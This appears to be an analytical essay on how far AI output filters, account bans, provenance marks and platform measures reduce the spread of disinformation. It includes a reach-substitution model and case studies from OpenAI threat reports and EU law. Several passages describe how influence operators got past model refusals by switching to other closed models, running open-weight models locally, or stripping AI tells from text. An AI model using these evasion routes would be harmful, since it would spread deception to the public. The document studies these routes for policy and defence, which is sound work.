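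Filters mostly don't change who sees disinformation. Rybar doesn't lose subscribers when a model refuses to write a tweet. But content sometimes gives people access to an audience they wouldn't otherwise have. The Iranian operators who invented seven journalists needed articles good enough for editors to accept, and a fake video of a politician gives an unknown account some of that politician's standing. A filter that blocked this content would also affect who the disinformation reached.

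### Why the audience cancels out

Suppose an account has *A* followers and a false message gets *c* views per follower, for a total of *A* × *c* views. If a filter blocks the message and the account posts nothing instead, it loses all of those views. If the account posts a replacement that gets 10% fewer views per follower, it loses 10% of the views. An account with more followers loses more views in each case, but the percentage lost is the same.

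Studies that predict reach compare published posts, so they don't show what would have happened if a post had never existed. A filter could therefore halve the total reach of AI-generated falsehoods by preventing some from being generated, even if follower counts explained 99% of the differences in reach between posts.

The effect of a filter depends on three other quantities:

- *b* is the share of exposure to AI-made falsehoods that the filter would block.
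- *s* is the share of the blocked exposure for which people substitute other false content.
- *k* is the number of views a substitute gets for each view the blocked message would have got.

(The letter *r* still means the average number of further posts that each post sets off.) The proportional reduction in exposure is

reduction = *b*(1 − *s*) + *bs*(1 − *k*)

The first term covers messages that nobody replaces, and the second covers the views lost because substitutes get fewer than the originals. Their sum simplifies to *b*(1 − *sk*).

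For example, if *b* is 0.8, *s* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.86, the filter blocks messages that would have received 800 of every 1,000 views. People replace the messages behind 720 of those views, but the substitutes get only 619. Total views fall by 181, or about 18%.

Nobody has measured *b* or *s*. I set *k* to 1/1.16, or about 0.86, because Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made misinformation on X got 16% more reposts than similar misinformation of other kinds. They also found that it got 12% more impressions, and using that figure instead would make *k* 0.89 and the reduction 16%.

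The table keeps *b* at 0.8 and varies the other two.

| Share of blocked exposure that people replace (*s*) | Reduction if *k* is 0.6 | If *k* is 0.86 | If *k* is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 56% | 46% | 40% |
| 75% | 44% | 28% | 20% |
| 90% | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| All | 32% | 11% | 0% |

The value of *k* could be near 0.6 if small differences in shareability compound. Under the branching formula, a substitute that is 14% less shareable gets about 96% as many views as the original when *r* is 0.23, but 64% as many when *r* is 0.8.

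*s* and *k* are interchangeable in the formula, but we know much less about *s*. It could be close to zero for a joker who gives up after one refusal and close to one for a government. When *k* is 0.86, raising *s* from zero to one lowers the reduction from 80% to 11%. So the argument against filters works for people who will replace nearly everything, provided the substitutes do about as well.

Even an 18% reduction could prevent a lot of exposure. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites an estimate that 34 false claims by Storm-1516, a Russian network, got 274 million views. An 18% reduction would prevent about 50 million views. But it isn't clear how much of the network's material a filter could block, and its operators seem unlikely to give up easily.

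Only false substitutes count toward *s*. If a pundit who can't get a fake picture posts a true story instead, the pundit's reach may stay the same while the reach of falsehoods drops. But the substitute can come from someone else. If everyone wants to see the first photo of an arrest and a filter stops one hobbyist from faking it, people may share another person's fake.

### How easily people find substitutes

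In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The user wanted to spread negative comments about Takaichi, send politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead largely as first described.

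According to the user's reports, the operators also had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on their own machines, so *s* was probably close to one for this group.

But the campaign seems to have reached almost nobody. OpenAI probably didn't find everything, but none of the YouTube videos it found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The operators could easily do without ChatGPT's help, but they still had almost no audience, as skeptics about filters would predict.

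A developer can't filter the outputs of a model that runs on someone else's computer. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but for written propaganda even a gap of several years might not matter much. GPT-3 could already write articles nearly as persuasive as those of professional propagandists, and today's open-weight models are far better than GPT-3.

Operators also switch between closed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025 to an operator OpenAI had banned the year before. In another case, a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and asked it for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Even a perfect filter at one company can therefore have little effect on the total amount of disinformation, because a determined user needs only one capable model that doesn't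 refuse.

People can also mislead without a model, by writing the text themselves or putting a false caption on real footage. Most of the misleading posts in the CONVEX data from X used miscaptioned media. *The Synthetic Media Shift* attributes this to how easy it is to reuse real pictures. Only 16% of the misleading image posts were AI-made, so even a filter that blocked every AI-made image would have left the other 84%. It would have removed about a quarter of the most popular 1%, where AI-made images were more common.

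With the illustrative numbers, a filter that cuts exposure to AI-made falsehoods by 18% would cut exposure to all misleading images by only about 3%, if AI-made images got an average number of views. That reduction could grow, since AI-made media, especially video, have become steadily more common in the data.

But old footage isn't always a good substitute. Someone who wants to show a bombed street can usually find a real one from another war, but no archive contains a video of a particular MP announcing a defection that never happened. A false written post about the defection would probably be less convincing than a video. So we should expect *s* or *k* to be lower for fakes that show a specific person doing a specific thing.

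### Requests that look innocent

A filter also has to recognize what to block, which limits *b*. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be part of an influence campaign or completely innocent.

One campaign in Argentina defended Konstantin Rudnev, whom news reports described as a Russian cult leader, after his arrest. The operators used ChatGPT to write short articles about general Argentine news and to translate articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. They posted some of these on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. A journalist covering the case might well ask for the same translations. The fake outlets made the campaign deceptive, but a model can't detect them from only a Russian article and a request to translate it.

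The requested content may even be true. Weber asked for a picture of Maduro under arrest, and American forces had just arrested him. A filter that checked the request against the news would have found nothing wrong with it. Other campaigns have mixed propaganda with links to real news stories. In the study of COVID vaccine links on Facebook, stories that fact-checkers hadn't flagged did far more to discourage vaccination than the flagged ones.

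Requests from influence campaigns are also rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate filter would mostly block innocent people. Suppose one translation request in 10,000 comes from a covert campaign, and a filter blocks 90% of the campaign requests and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 from propagandists and 9,999 from everyone else, or about 111 innocent requests for each one from a propagandist.

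A developer can detect misuse much more accurately by looking at many requests from the same account. Suppose the error rates are the same, and the developer investigates an account if at least five of its last ten requests look suspicious. If the errors were independent, this rule would catch nearly every propagandist and only about one innocent user in 40 million. The errors aren't independent, because a professional translator of Russian news would repeatedly make requests that look suspicious. Still, the calculation shows why Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should look for misuse in accounts rather than in single requests.

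A filter could avoid judging intentions by refusing an entire category, such as realistic pictures of living politicians. This would have stopped Weber, but it would also stop satirists, campaigners, and teachers showing a class how easy such pictures are to make. Much of what it blocked would be harmless, like the jokes and campaign art among the AI images in the 2024 election data. Unlike a cartoonist who can draw, someone who relied on the model may have no other way to make the picture.

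These refusals also create a political problem. To block misleading claims about a disputed subject, a developer has to decide which claims are misleading, and its users will include people on both sides. The refusals may affect propagandists least, since a government can run its own model, while a volunteer for a small campaign probably won't.

### Where filters do more

The best evidence that people cannot easily replace filtered outputs by other means comes from sexual images rather than politics. In late December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* describes the "avalanche" of sexualized fakes of women and girls that users then made and shared directly on X.

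Nudification apps could already produce such pictures, but many people apparently did with one tap in Grok what they hadn't bothered to do with a separate app. They seem to have been less persistent in looking for substitutes than the operators of the Takaichi campaign. If so, a filter on Grok would have prevented many of these images, though it couldn't have stopped the most determined users. However, the feature also put the images directly in front of other people on X, so the episode doesn't show how much was due to easier production and how much to easier sharing.

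The case for filtering intimate fakes is strong even if filtering doesn't change how far they spread. A fake can do serious harm even if only the victim's classmates see it, or if someone only threatens to post it. Euronews cites a study in which such threats were associated with higher odds of self-harm and suicide attempts. Preventing one intimate fake can therefore matter much more than preventing one of a thousand similar political posts, which may change nothing.

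Impersonation is similar. A fake identity card or legal document used in a scam needs to fool only one person. In a scam that OpenAI investigated, people posing as lawyers used the company's models to make fake bar association membership cards. A filter that detected such documents could have made it harder for the scammers to support their claim to be lawyers, although they could still have used an ordinary image editor.

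Filters can also raise the cost of producing content in bulk. On a ranked feed where one picture in a thousand spreads widely, a spammer who posts 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance that at least one will do so. At 10 cents a picture, that costs $100. If a filter forces the spammer to use a method that costs $1 a picture, the same budget buys 100 pictures and the chance falls to 10%.

This benefit disappears if another model produces pictures just as easily. It is therefore greatest for content that open-weight models make badly or that takes a lot of skill to make by hand. Delays can matter too. Weber posted his picture within 20 minutes of Trump's announcement, and a fake that took him a day to make would have had to compete with real photographs.

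Finally, filtering has its full effect on what a developer's own chatbot tells users, because a propagandist using another model can't insert the blocked answer into that conversation.

### Bans, marks and changes to the feed

Banning a model's user has some of the same weaknesses as filtering. The user can open another account or switch to another model, as the operators of Stop News did. But investigators can learn a lot from an account before they close it. OpenAI discovered how far the Takaichi campaign had got because the user came back for help with the reports after ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign.

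Investigators can also exchange leads with platforms, which control the operators' access to their audiences. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the campaign about African politics, and removed the Facebook pages that had posted the campaign's content, one of which had about 3,000 followers. The operators could have replaced a blocked article the same day, but finding another 3,000 followers would have taken longer. Audiences sometimes move to similar accounts, though, as we saw with Twitter's removals.

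Provenance marks, such as a watermark or signed data about how someone made a file, show where the file came from. They don't prevent people from posting AI-made content, but they help others recognize it afterwards. The hidden watermark in Weber's picture helped fact-checkers but didn't stop the picture from spreading. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that someone who receives a marked image from a friend in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only software can read. To reduce reach, platforms would have to look for the marks and label the posts or rank them lower.

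Marks that identify AI output can't help with miscaptioned footage, and people who run their own models may be able to leave them out. Propagandists already try to hide the signs of AI. Someone removed the long dashes from one ChatGPT article before it appeared on a Ghanaian news site, which left the text garbled. Marks may also mislead people who assume that anything unmarked is real.

Platforms can act to limit the spread itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated the effects of such actions using 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election. In their model, each post draws attention to a false story according to how many followers the poster has, and the attention fades over time. They fitted the model to each burst and simulated what would have happened if Twitter had intervened.

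| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts about false stories |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about a story after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove everything about a story after four hours | 56% |
| Make every false story 10% less viral after four hours | 45% |
| Get users to share 10% less misinformation | 26% |
| Get users to share 20% less misinformation | 40% |
| Ban verified accounts after they share three false stories | 13% |
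| A modest combination of measures | 53% |

Small changes in sharing have large effects because they compound. If an output filter left propagandists with slightly less shareable material, that reduction would compound too, but only for misinformation that comes from AI models.

The modest combination applies several weak measures at once. Twitter would make 5% of the stories 10% less viral after two hours and remove a fifth of those stories after four hours. It would also show users prompts that reduce their sharing of misinformation by 10%, keep existing bans in place, and apply the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. An account would get a strike whether it wrote the false post or only retweeted it, because otherwise a large account could avoid strikes by retweeting small accounts that are easy to replace.

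The largest reductions depend on a platform finding every false story almost immediately. If it removed only one story in five, chosen at random, the 94% reduction would shrink to about 19%. Bans based on follower counts had a large effect only when they covered accounts with as few as 10,000 followers, which would remove tens of thousands of people. Nobody has tested the combination on a real platform, and the model covers only Twitter.

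The 53% also can't be fairly compared with the 18% in the filtering example, because the simulation assumes that people who can't share one false story don't share another instead, which effectively sets *s* to zero. With that assumption, the example filter would reduce exposure to AI-made falsehoods by 80%. Platform measures probably have an advantage, because they apply to false stories from any source, including human writers and old footage. But the size of that advantage is unknown, partly because nobody has measured how often people replace what a platform removes.

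### What OpenAI decided about persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it needs before releasing a model. Under the original version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025.

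OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) excludes persuasion for two reasons. Many of the problems with AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and persuasion doesn't meet the framework's criteria, which cover only severe harm. The framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

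Another of OpenAI's criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale and for the same cost with the tools of 2021. This resembles the argument about substitution, since governments could already hire people to write propaganda. But OpenAI doesn't say that persuasion failed this criterion, and cheaper propaganda could arguably meet it.

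OpenAI kept its filters after the decision. The company still prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views and says it has safeguards to enforce this. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company will address persuasion through its published rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Reactions were mixed. One critic told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Another safety researcher thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was treating persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem when it might not stay that way.

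The difficulty of testing is a good reason to monitor how people use a model, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The framework's definition of severe harm also fits political harm poorly. A campaign that changed the result of an election might kill nobody and cause no measurable economic damage, so it could fall outside the framework even if everyone agreed that it was a disaster.

Other frameworks do cover harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its own in September 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, also lists it as a systemic risk and includes influence campaigns. But OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. This seems right for covert campaigns, since many of the requests look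 innocent. It is less convincing for the chatbot's own persuasiveness, which researchers have measured in conversations with tens of thousands of people.

### What European law now requires

The EU has chosen marking for most AI content and filtering for one narrow kind. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) confirms that the later deadline took effect as planned, so the duty now covers both groups.

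Since August, people and organizations that use AI have also had to label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary and describes practical ways to comply. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A covert campaign is unlikely to label its own fakes, so the marks that providers add automatically probably matter more for disinformation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text. It is too early to know whether any of these measures has affected what spreads.

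The EU went further on intimate fakes and child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans marketing AI systems intended to produce them. The ban also covers general-purpose systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The regulation's examples of such measures include training models to refuse and filtering their outputs.

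The regulation justifies these restrictions on expression as closely tailored. For intimate material, they cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent, and exclude cartoons. A similar rule for political falsehoods would be much harder to write, because a picture doesn't show whether the person posting it will call it a joke or a news photograph.

Even the narrow rule leaves difficult questions. Tech Policy Press warned during the negotiations that providers might disagree about which safeguards were effective, and wanted outsiders to be able to test them. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take reasonable precautions shouldn't be liable when other people misuse their models. The final text partly addresses this by making the assessment of corrective measures depend on how a provider releases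 its system. But a provider can't update a copy that someone has already downloaded, so some people will still be able to generate content that the law requires other companies to block.
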